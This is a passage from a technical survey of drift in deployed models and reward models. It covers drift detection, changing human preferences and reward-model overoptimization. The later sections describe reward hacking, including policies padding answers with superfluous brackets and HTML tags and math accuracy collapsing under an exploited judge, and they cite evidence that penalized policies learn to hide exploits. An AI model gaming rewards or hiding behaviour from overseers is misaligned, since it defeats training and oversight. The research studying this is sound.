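As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of each learner's changes went to another learner. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop. Moving the learners did not help in a simulated news recommender, where readers' interests and loyalty depended on what the system showed them. The outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made the readership and its interests change faster. This extra drift appeared only in learners with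 more than about 60% accuracy. Because the readers' reactions were built into the simulation, the results are evidence of how learners exploit such reactions, but not of how real readers behave.

### Why ordinary detectors cannot identify the cause

Suppose that readmissions among high-risk patients fall from 30% to 15% in two hospitals. In one, they fall because staff act on the model's warnings. In the other, nobody reads the warnings, and a new drug causes the fall. The recorded inputs, predictions and outcomes could be identical in both hospitals, so a detector that uses only these records could not distinguish the two cases. Labels make it possible to detect a change in P(Y|X), but not to determine whether the model's predictions caused it.

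Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain that when predictions affect only the outcome, an unrecorded prediction acts as a hidden context. A new model can then change P(Y|X) even if each prediction has the same effect as before. Measuring that effect requires recording the predictions, but this may not be enough. A deterministic model gives the same prediction to all patients with the same inputs, so the records do not show what would have happened after a different prediction.

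Adding randomness to the predictions makes it possible to compare outcomes for similar cases that received different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect of predictions on outcomes can also be measured without randomness, for example when a model makes only a few distinct predictions and the outcome otherwise varies smoothly with the inputs. Patients just above and just below a cut-off are then almost alike but receive different predictions.

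### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a detector that varies predictions deliberately. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, works as follows for two classes:

1. Divide the range of one feature into groups. Predict class 1 for every example in one group and class 0 for every example in the next, whatever the examples look like.
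2. After a fixed number of examples, called a trial, swap the two predictions. Keep swapping them after each trial.
3. In each trial, compare the first and last examples (100 of each by default) to measure how much more or less common each class became where the predictions were right and where they were wrong.
4. At the end, test whether these two sets of changes differ.

If a successful loan application encourages similar people to apply, applications become more common from whichever group is currently being approved. After each swap, the growth moves to the other group. Exogenous drift is not expected to follow the swaps, so it should affect right and wrong predictions about equally.

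Gower-Winter and colleagues ran most tests 50 times on streams of 100,000 examples. No real dataset with known model-induced drift existed, so they added artificial feedback to three real datasets. On the water-quality and loan datasets, the method detected the feedback almost every time unless it was extremely weak. On the credit card fraud dataset, where only 0.172% of examples were fraudulent, it failed to detect the feedback in both classes at every strength.

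Without feedback, the method still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. At the 1% significance level used, a well-calibrated test should give a false alarm for each class in only about 1% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the observed rates low, but the upper end of the range is too high for an alarm alone to be strong evidence of feedback. Exogenous drift can also make the method give wrong results if many examples move from one group to the other within a trial, and sudden changes that come more often than the swaps make real feedback harder to detect.

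They also tested two ordinary detectors in simulations without exogenous drift. ADWIN reliably detected all but the weakest feedback from a simple threshold classifier. DDM detected none, because the feedback made the classifier more accurate and DDM reacts only to rising errors. If there had also been exogenous drift, it would have been impossible to tell from ADWIN's alarms which kind of drift had caused them.

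The main drawback of CheckerBoard is that it makes many wrong predictions. It sets each prediction without regard to the example's label, and the swaps make about half of these predictions wrong. Using the method on only part of the stream reduces the number of wrong predictions, but it also makes the method less likely to detect feedback. In one experiment, CheckerBoard detected feedback in all runs when it made every prediction, in 58% when the threshold classifier made a quarter of them, and in 4% when the classifier made half. The classifier's constant predictions soon pushed the stream into a stable state, which left little change to detect.

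In a hospital, deliberately wrong predictions could mean withholding care from patients who need it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses the less drastic option of leaving some patients without a score. Their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care and provide data for retraining, but these patients lose any benefit of the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly choosing which hospitals or wards use the model. This would measure its effect on patients directly, but such a trial can take years, and exogenous drift may make the model outdated before the results arrive.

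## Reward models when preferences, instructions or prompts change

A reward model can go out of date even if nobody uses it to train a policy. People ask new kinds of questions, change their minds about what makes a good answer, or follow new instructions when they judge. For a reward model that compares two responses, the input X is a prompt with both responses and the label Y is the preferred one. Other reward models grade a single response as pass or fail. The types of drift apply to the two kinds as follows:

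| | Choosing between two responses | Grading one response |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | New kinds of prompts or responses, judged as before | The same |
| Prior shift | No useful meaning | More or fewer responses pass, but passing and failing responses each look as before |
| Real concept drift | Judges choose differently between the same two responses | The same response is more or less likely to pass |

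Suppose a reward model predicts 80% of choices about everyday questions and 65% of choices about programming. If programming grows from 20% to 50% of prompts, the model's overall accuracy falls from 77% to 72.5%, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes long-term shifts in the subjects and uses of prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models by giving each one a single Bradley-Terry score for all prompts. In a simulation, this ranking became unreliable when the mix of prompts changed after some models had been retired, because their scores still reflected the old mix.

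Prior shift has little meaning for pairs because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. If the order is random, judges will prefer the first response about half the time, apart from any position bias. Prior shift is meaningful for pass/fail grades. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% through prior shift, the odds of passing grow by a factor of 2.67 for every response, so a response that had a 50% chance of passing now has a 73% chance. But judges read a response before they grade it, so by the causal rule of thumb, it is more natural to expect covariate shift when a better model starts writing the responses.

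A new mix of judges changes how often people prefer one response to the other, so real concept drift can occur even when no individual changes their mind. The judge's identity is then a hidden context.

### Stricter judges on Chatbot Arena

Pass-or-fail labels are more exposed to changing standards than choices between two responses. Suppose a response with score r(a) passes if it is good enough compared with a standard c, which changes over time:

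P(a passes at t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − c_t)))

If the standard c rises from 0 to 0.5, a response with a score of 1.5 passes 73% of the time instead of 82%. In a comparison, c cancels out because only the difference between the two scores matters, so a judge who becomes stricter by the same amount for all responses still makes the same choices.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this pattern in 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could choose one of two answers, call a tie or vote that both were bad. The analysis used only models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. The rise was 1.90 points a month when the analysis compared each voter only with that voter's own earlier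 votes, so new voters joining does not explain the rise. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The vote records contain no text, and the same two models answered different prompts each time. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, but controlling for language, difficulty and other recorded features lowered it only to 1.57 points a month. Choices were stable on average, but this could hide opposite changes on different subjects.

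The site-wide share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Much better models had joined, but the stricter standard roughly cancelled out their improvement. A developer who monitored only this share would have missed both changes.

### Revised instructions and changing AI graders

Developers can cause sudden drift on a known date by revising the written standard for labellers or AI graders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), dated January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses, and that the new version moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles. Rankings made before and after the change may therefore follow different standards. Measuring how many rankings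 changed, if any, would require ranking the same responses under both versions.

This drift is easier to handle than most because its date is known. Developers can store the version of the standard with each label and give that version to the reward model as an input, as with the month in the December spam example. They still need some new labels, because none exist under the new version at first. If an AI grader applies the standard, it can judge the old pairs again under the new version for the cost of the computation.

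AI graders can also change while their instructions stay the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which several chatbots scored the same items repeatedly over some weeks. Mistral's average drift in scores of presidential actions grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because its provider changed the system mid-month. All the chatbots' scores also varied more between days than within one day, most likely because the items came in a different order on different days. Developers tracking a grader over time should therefore keep the whole prompt identical.

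### Repeated judgments about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how consistently people answer the same question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeats.

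On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered at random six to ten times would do so 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because the most common answer is identified afterwards. The least stable comparisons therefore had more than half the rate expected from random answers.

People were less consistent on comparisons they found harder, and Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are not just random noise. The argument is weak because noise produces the same pattern in the Bradley-Terry model. If two options' scores differ by 3, a judge with fixed scores picks the higher-scoring one 95% of the time and answers differently on about 9% of repeats. If the scores differ by 0.2, the judge answers differently on about half.

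The growth of the disagreement over time is better evidence of drift. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on random pairs of patients. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone would make them disagree, but the disagreement wouldn't grow with the gap between sessions. However, the correlation was only −0.12, and even the people who completed all five sessions took only about eight days on average.

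Unstable judges were also harder to predict. When models were trained separately on each person, error was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and fitted models were least stable than for those who were most stable on both counts. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Much of this difference could be noise, because if a person chooses one patient 80% of the time, nobody can predict that choice with more than 80% accuracy. A clearer sign of drift is that models trained on one session made more errors on later questions as the distance from that session grew. For the least stable group, this trend was significant in three of four tests.

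### Separating noise from drift

Repeats within a session measure noise, and repeats between sessions measure noise and drift together. Suppose a judge prefers response a with probability q₁ in the first session and q₂ in the second, and each answer is independent of the others. Two answers from session 1 differ with probability 2q₁(1 − q₁), and likewise for session 2. One answer from each session differs with probability q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-session rates from the between-session rate leaves:

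extra disagreement = (q₁ − q₂)²

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, answers differ 32% of the time within the first session, 48% within the second and 44% between them. The between-session rate is only 4 percentage points above the average of the two within-session rates, which is 40%. Even a substantial change of opinion therefore adds little to the disagreement caused by noise, and detecting it takes many repeats. If judges remember their first answer within a session, the within-session rate will be too low and the method will overstate drift.

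The kidney study had both kinds of repeats, but its figure of 6% to 20% pools them, so it doesn't measure how much people's views changed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test with real chatbot answers. Ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own questions, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The test had no same-day repeats, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise.

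### The time-dependent Bradley-Terry model and NS-DPO

If preferences do drift, the Bradley-Terry scores need a time index:

P(judge prefers a to b at t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a,t) − r(b,t))))

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use this model in a method called NS-DPO. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the score of response y, so raising the probability of a response relative to the reference policy raises its score. NS-DPO fits only the scores for the present time T and fades older comparisons:

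loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln P_T(the choice made at t)

P_T is the probability under the current scores, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. For data spread evenly over 100 steps, the effective sample size is about 39% of the original.

For a simple class of policies, Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much less reward the method earns than the best policy for current preferences. The bound grows with the square root of the total drift, which corresponds to the path length described earlier, and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. If the total drift stayed the same, sixteen times as many comparisons would halve the bound. The proof requires a known upper limit on the drift to set γ.

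The experiments used only simulated drift. In one set, the preferred answers to survey questions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In another, the reward model that labelled the comparisons was replaced with a different one at a chosen step. A third set changed from a score for helpfulness to one for safety, either suddenly or gradually. The researchers trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how often its scores matched the latest preferences.

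NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy on the survey questions, compared with about 55% for DPO. Its lead was as large as 20 percentage points when the changes were strong and recent. NS-DPO did better because it gives recent comparisons more weight. If the labels change at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons are up to date, but with γ = 0.95 they receive 65% of the total weight. Adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped DPO, as one would expect when the training data contain no examples from the present step.

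These results show that fading works when old labels are mostly wrong. In the tests where the labelling reward model switched, NS-DPO beat DPO only when the two reward models disagreed on more than 70% of the training pairs. Neither the kidney study nor the Chatbot Arena votes show a reversal of preferences on that scale. In the tests with helpfulness and safety, the researchers calculated γ from the true date of the change, which developers would know after revising a written standard but not after a gradual change in taste. NS-DPO matched DPO on data without drift, so fading may do little harm when comparisons are plentiful.

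Fading addresses only outdated labels. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes a learned reward that is outdated from one that a policy exploits during training. Such exploitation can happen even if every label is recent.

### Reward models tested on other datasets

Few public datasets contain judgments of the same kind collected over several years, so researchers often test a reward model on a different dataset instead. In May 2026, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with three datasets about helpfulness. Their main subject was training on labels from a weaker model, but they also trained reward models on each dataset's own labels. The table shows how often these models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, predicted the preferred response:

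| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 79.3% to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, partly because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% on it, so the loss from training on a different dataset is about 12 points rather than 18. This loss averaged 5.2 points across all the tests, which included a second family of models and three harmlessness datasets.

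A change of dataset is only a stand-in for change over time, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Prompts average 565 tokens (short pieces of text) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 and 56. The labels also differ, since people made simple choices for Anthropic Helpful and graded choices for HelpSteer3, while the language model GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and do not separate its parts. The loss could therefore come from covariate shift, real concept drift or both, and the table does not show how much accuracy a reward model would lose in a year of use on one product.

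### Relabelling a fixed set of pairs

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time. Chen and colleagues suggest using fixed prompts and answers as a reference, which would hold constant what their own data could not. A practical check for a reward model could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs from those the model has to score, and keep it out of all training.
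2. Every few months, have judges label the sample under the current instructions without seeing the earlier labels. In each round, have them judge every pair twice, some time apart, to measure noise.
3. Compare disagreement between rounds with disagreement within rounds.
4. Label a new sample of recent pairs as well, and measure the reward model's accuracy on both samples.

If the model's accuracy is still 75% on the fixed pairs with their new labels, but 66% on recent pairs, the likely problem is covariate shift, and the model needs labels for the new kinds of prompts. If its accuracy has fallen to 66% on the fixed pairs too, the judgments have changed. The recent sample is necessary because the fixed pairs alone would miss a problem with new subjects.

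The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose judges disagree on 25% of pairs within a round and 30% between rounds. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so chance could explain the extra 5. With 1,500 pairs it is about 1.6 points, and the difference is clear. Having some of the same people return each time helps distinguish changed opinions from a changed pool of judges. After a revision of the written standard, judges should label the sample under both versions in the same week, so that the comparison measures the effect of the new text rather than the passage of time.

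A fixed reference can also correct the results of pass-or-fail grading. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model's own pairs. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

Whether a reward model should follow a change in the labels depends on why developers asked for the judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers: extending the designers' own judgments, providing evidence, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. If labellers have authority because they represent the public, a lasting change in their views is a reason to retrain the reward model. If they are meant to apply the designers' written standard, and that standard has not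 changed, the developers should correct the labelling instead.

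## Reward models when a policy is optimized against them

A reward model can become unreliable even if the prompts, judges and instructions stay the same. Developers train it on comparisons between one policy's responses, then train that policy to get higher scores from it. The reward model then has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. This is optimization-induced shift, a kind of model-induced drift in which inputs become more common because the model scores them highly. Past some point, it leads to overoptimization, where the scores keep rising but the responses get worse.

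### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of responses carry a flaw, such as an invented reference, which judges always dislike but the reward model always ranks top. The system returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the n has the flaw:

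P(flawed) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Samples per prompt | Flawed responses returned | Pairs with exactly one flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 46% |

The judges would still make the same choice between any two responses, so P(Y|X) has not changed and this is covariate shift. The last column gives the share of pairs of returned responses to the same prompt that the reward model is certain to get wrong. If it gets 75% of the other pairs right, its accuracy is 73.5% on the original responses but only 40% on those chosen from 100. A test on the original responses would barely reveal the problem.

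Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the policy itself. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(score gap/β). If 1% of responses are flawed and they score 3 points more than all others, a β of 1 multiplies their odds by 20 and raises their share to 17%. A β of 0.5 raises it to 80%. A stronger penalty would slow the spread of the flaw and of a real improvement worth 3 points equally.

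*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more familiar example. A reward model may learn that longer answers tend to be better, and the policy then writes needlessly long ones.

### Gold reward models and fitted curves

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because it takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxy and gold models.

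The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a measures the early benefit of optimization, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5. This takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and using more would make the responses worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

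Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

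Random errors in the proxy's scores would make the real gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions they would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Experiments with a gold model cannot detect cases where the judges' labels differ from what people want. The gold model may also share some of the proxy's errors, and the experiments would then understate the problem. Stronger evidence comes from tasks with answers that a program can check. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small language model on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. Although the judge had the correct answers, the trained model's accuracy fell from 37.5%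 to 1.9% when nothing restrained the optimization. With a KL penalty, accuracy instead rose to 55.5%. In similar runs with a smaller model, the policy learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags.

Methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model, can also get worse as training continues, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this can happen before the end of the first pass through the data.

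### The argument from misspecification

In July 2025, Ackermann and colleagues argued that overoptimization is covariate shift under misspecification. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A reward model fits the comparisons from the starting policy as well as its form allows.
2. If no choice of parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, the best fit depends on which responses are common, as with the straight line fitted to a curve.
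3. Each change to the policy makes different responses common, so a different reward model now fits best.
4. Standard training keeps the old one. Even unlimited labels for the starting policy's responses would not correct it, so training may never reach the best policy.

As with covariate shift in general, the cause could instead be a lack of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the optimized policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the original comparisons. The gold-model experiments fit both explanations, since larger proxies and more labels each helped. Importance weighting helps only if the cause is misspecification.

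Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, using the importance weights derived earlier. For a pair of responses a and b to the same prompt, the weight is:

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

This ratio has to be estimated for spam filters, but it can be computed directly for language models because they give the probability of any response. The method therefore needs no new responses or labels. After every 100,000 training samples, it recomputes the weights and retrains the reward model. It also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and resets parts of the training algorithm.

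Results on a small artificial task support the theory. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too simple to fit the true reward everywhere. With the full weights, the policy came close to the best possible performance in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

For language models, the researchers used a gold reward model to label the training data and to judge the results. The win rate is how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the dataset:

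| Task | Policy | Standard training | Importance-weighted retraining, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs, three per method. The large gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the improvement does not depend on one gold model.

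### What caused the gain

The full method makes several changes at once. To separate them, Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them alone on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| With resets of the training algorithm only | 60.0% |
| With a new KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

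The new KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points. The other 4.2 are not much more than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points in the main experiment.

The weights were almost equal because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, and the new policy makes each token about 1.65 times as probable. The ratios for all 200 tokens multiply to e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, which the power reduces to about 1.1. In the main experiments, the researchers also used a mixture in the denominator, which limits the ratio to 10 before the power applies, so no weight could exceed about 1.002.

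Weights this close to 1 could hardly correct the flaw in the best-of-100 example. Flawed responses become 63 times as common, but their weight would be only 63 to the power 0.001, or about 1.004. The retrained reward model would still learn from data in which about 1% of responses have the flaw, although the true share is now 63%.

Ackermann and colleagues justify the power by saying that, for their chat responses of 106 tokens, it roughly gives the geometric mean of the single-token ratios. But a pair of responses has 212 tokens, so that mean would require a power of about 0.005, five times the power they use.

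Larger powers did not consistently help or hurt. In a test with two rounds and no mixture, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard training. A power of 0.03 turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into 20, while a power of 0.001 turns it into 1.1, so the win rates should have differed clearly if the weights were responsible for the gain. The result is less surprising given Wang and colleagues' finding that weights lose their effect in flexible networks trained with the usual losses.

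Ackermann and colleagues did not retrain the reward model with equal weights, so it is unclear whether importance weighting caused the remaining improvement. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make somewhat different errors, so the policy would lose some of the reward it had gained by exploiting the first. That alone could explain the remaining improvement. They also did not test the new KL reference together with the resets of the training algorithm.

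The February 2026 paper on gradient regularization, which has the same first author, strengthens this doubt. On the same summarization task, moving the KL reference at regular intervals raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% while the reward model stayed the same. It also raised the win rates of two other policies by 8 and 16 points, but did not help a fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 78.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier 73.6% because the training algorithm was different.

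In practice, moving the reference worked better than any fixed penalty, but it is not obvious why. In theory, the best policy after three such rounds is the same as with one fixed reference and a third of the penalty, which would only spread a flaw faster. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that long training within each round leads to "flat" regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score. Very different scores for nearly identical responses are often errors, and a flat region contains fewer of them. In their measurements, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell as training reached flatter regions.

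They then trained policies with a direct penalty on steepness instead of a KL penalty. On chat tasks, this gave higher win rates than the KL penalty for all three policy sizes, including 59.2% against 52.8% for the largest. Moving the KL reference had mixed results on these tasks, with a win rate of 49.2% for the largest policy. They acknowledge that a steepness penalty may fail if the reward model overrates a whole flat region. This could happen if a made-up citation always scores highly, however the policy words it.

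These experiments are good evidence for changing how the policy trains, but they do not show that importance weighting makes reward models for language more accurate.

### New labels for the new policy

New comparisons between the current policy's responses supply examples that weighting cannot. In the best-of-100 example, about 20 of every 1,000 original pairs have exactly one flawed response, compared with about 464 of every 1,000 new pairs. Training on the new pairs gives the reward model ample evidence that judges dislike the flaw. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers repeat this cycle of labelling, retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy.

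Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, then:

extra gold score = b × d × ln k

A second round therefore adds 0.69 × b × d, a third adds 0.41 × b × d and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. The formula predicts diminishing returns, but it cannot hold for an unlimited number of very short rounds.

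*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, May 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF and scored the results with a gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters and the policy had 410 million, all very small by current standards. Gold scores improved from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every version.

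Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Some of the benefit probably came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But using only the latest comparisons also helped considerably, even though the amount of data stayed the same. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence whether the reward model used all the comparisons, a sample of them or only the latest.

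Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy and found that returning to the original policy in every round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a newly trained reward model. One likely reason is that their responses had become less varied, so later training had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

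Rarer flaws could explain why some overoptimization remained. Suppose new labels eliminate the original flaw, but the reward model now ranks responses with another flaw highest, and that flaw occurs in 0.1% of responses. Only about two of 1,000 original pairs would contain exactly one response with this flaw, but best-of-100 sampling would return such a response 9.5% of the time. Developers would therefore need another round of labeling to correct it.

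Correcting a single known error takes less work than collecting a full round of labels. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes predicting the effect of such a correction by comparing the old and new reward models' scores on the policy's responses. The paper also cites evidence that a policy penalized for exploiting a detected error can learn to hide the behaviour, so a drop in visible cases does not prove that a correction worked.

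### Updates from the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. In the paper's measurements, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels.

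At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The method then trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. Training the reward model this way adds little computation because it changes only the final scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states.

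With LLaMA 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The answers were 8% shorter than with standard training, so the gain did not come from exploiting a preference for longer answers. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.8%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%, which is good evidence that the hidden states carry useful information.

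R2M trains the reward model on labels derived from the model's own rankings. If the model ranks a response with an invented reference highest, that response is labeled as preferred, and the update reinforces the error unless the hidden states change the ranking. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the LLaMA experiment. But that dataset contains existing responses rather than those of the newly optimized policy, so the result does not show whether the reward model became more accurate where overoptimization occurs. Testing that would require independent judgments of the new policy's responses.

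## Why drift from outside differs from shift caused by optimization

A reward model can lose accuracy because the world changes or because a policy learns to exploit it. Both can be covariate shift, so the standard definitions do not separate them. The difference is that training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, whereas users who start asking about tax law do so for reasons unrelated to the reward model's errors.

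### The argument

1. Optimization selects outputs by the model's score.
2. Selection by score favours outputs that the model overrates.
3. Retraining the model changes which of its errors optimization selects next.
4. The score can therefore rise while quality falls.

If these premises are true, methods that assume drift is independent of the model are not guaranteed to work on shift caused by optimization. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors make this assumption. A detector that monitors responses would raise an alarm early in almost any training run, because training is meant to change the responses. A detector that raises an alarm only when the reward score falls might never raise one.

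Forgetting old data can also hurt performance when optimization causes the shift. Real concept drift makes some old labels wrong, but optimization by itself leaves the old comparisons correct, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all of them.

| | Exogenous drift | Optimization-induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Not aimed at the model's errors | Towards outputs the model overrates |
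| Speed | Depends on outside events | Depends on how hard developers optimize |
| With a different model | The same drift | Different outputs become common |
| Usual symptom | More errors on new labels; scores may rise or fall | Scores rise, whether or not quality does |
| Waiting while training continues | The change may reverse, as after a blip | Exploited errors tend to spread |
| Stopping training | The drift continues | The shift stops, but the policy keeps its flaws |
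| Retraining the model on new labels | Helps until the next outside change | Corrects known errors, and the policy may find others |

### Testing the premises

Optimization selects responses by score, but only from those the policy generates. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training therefore cannot spread an error that never appears in any group.

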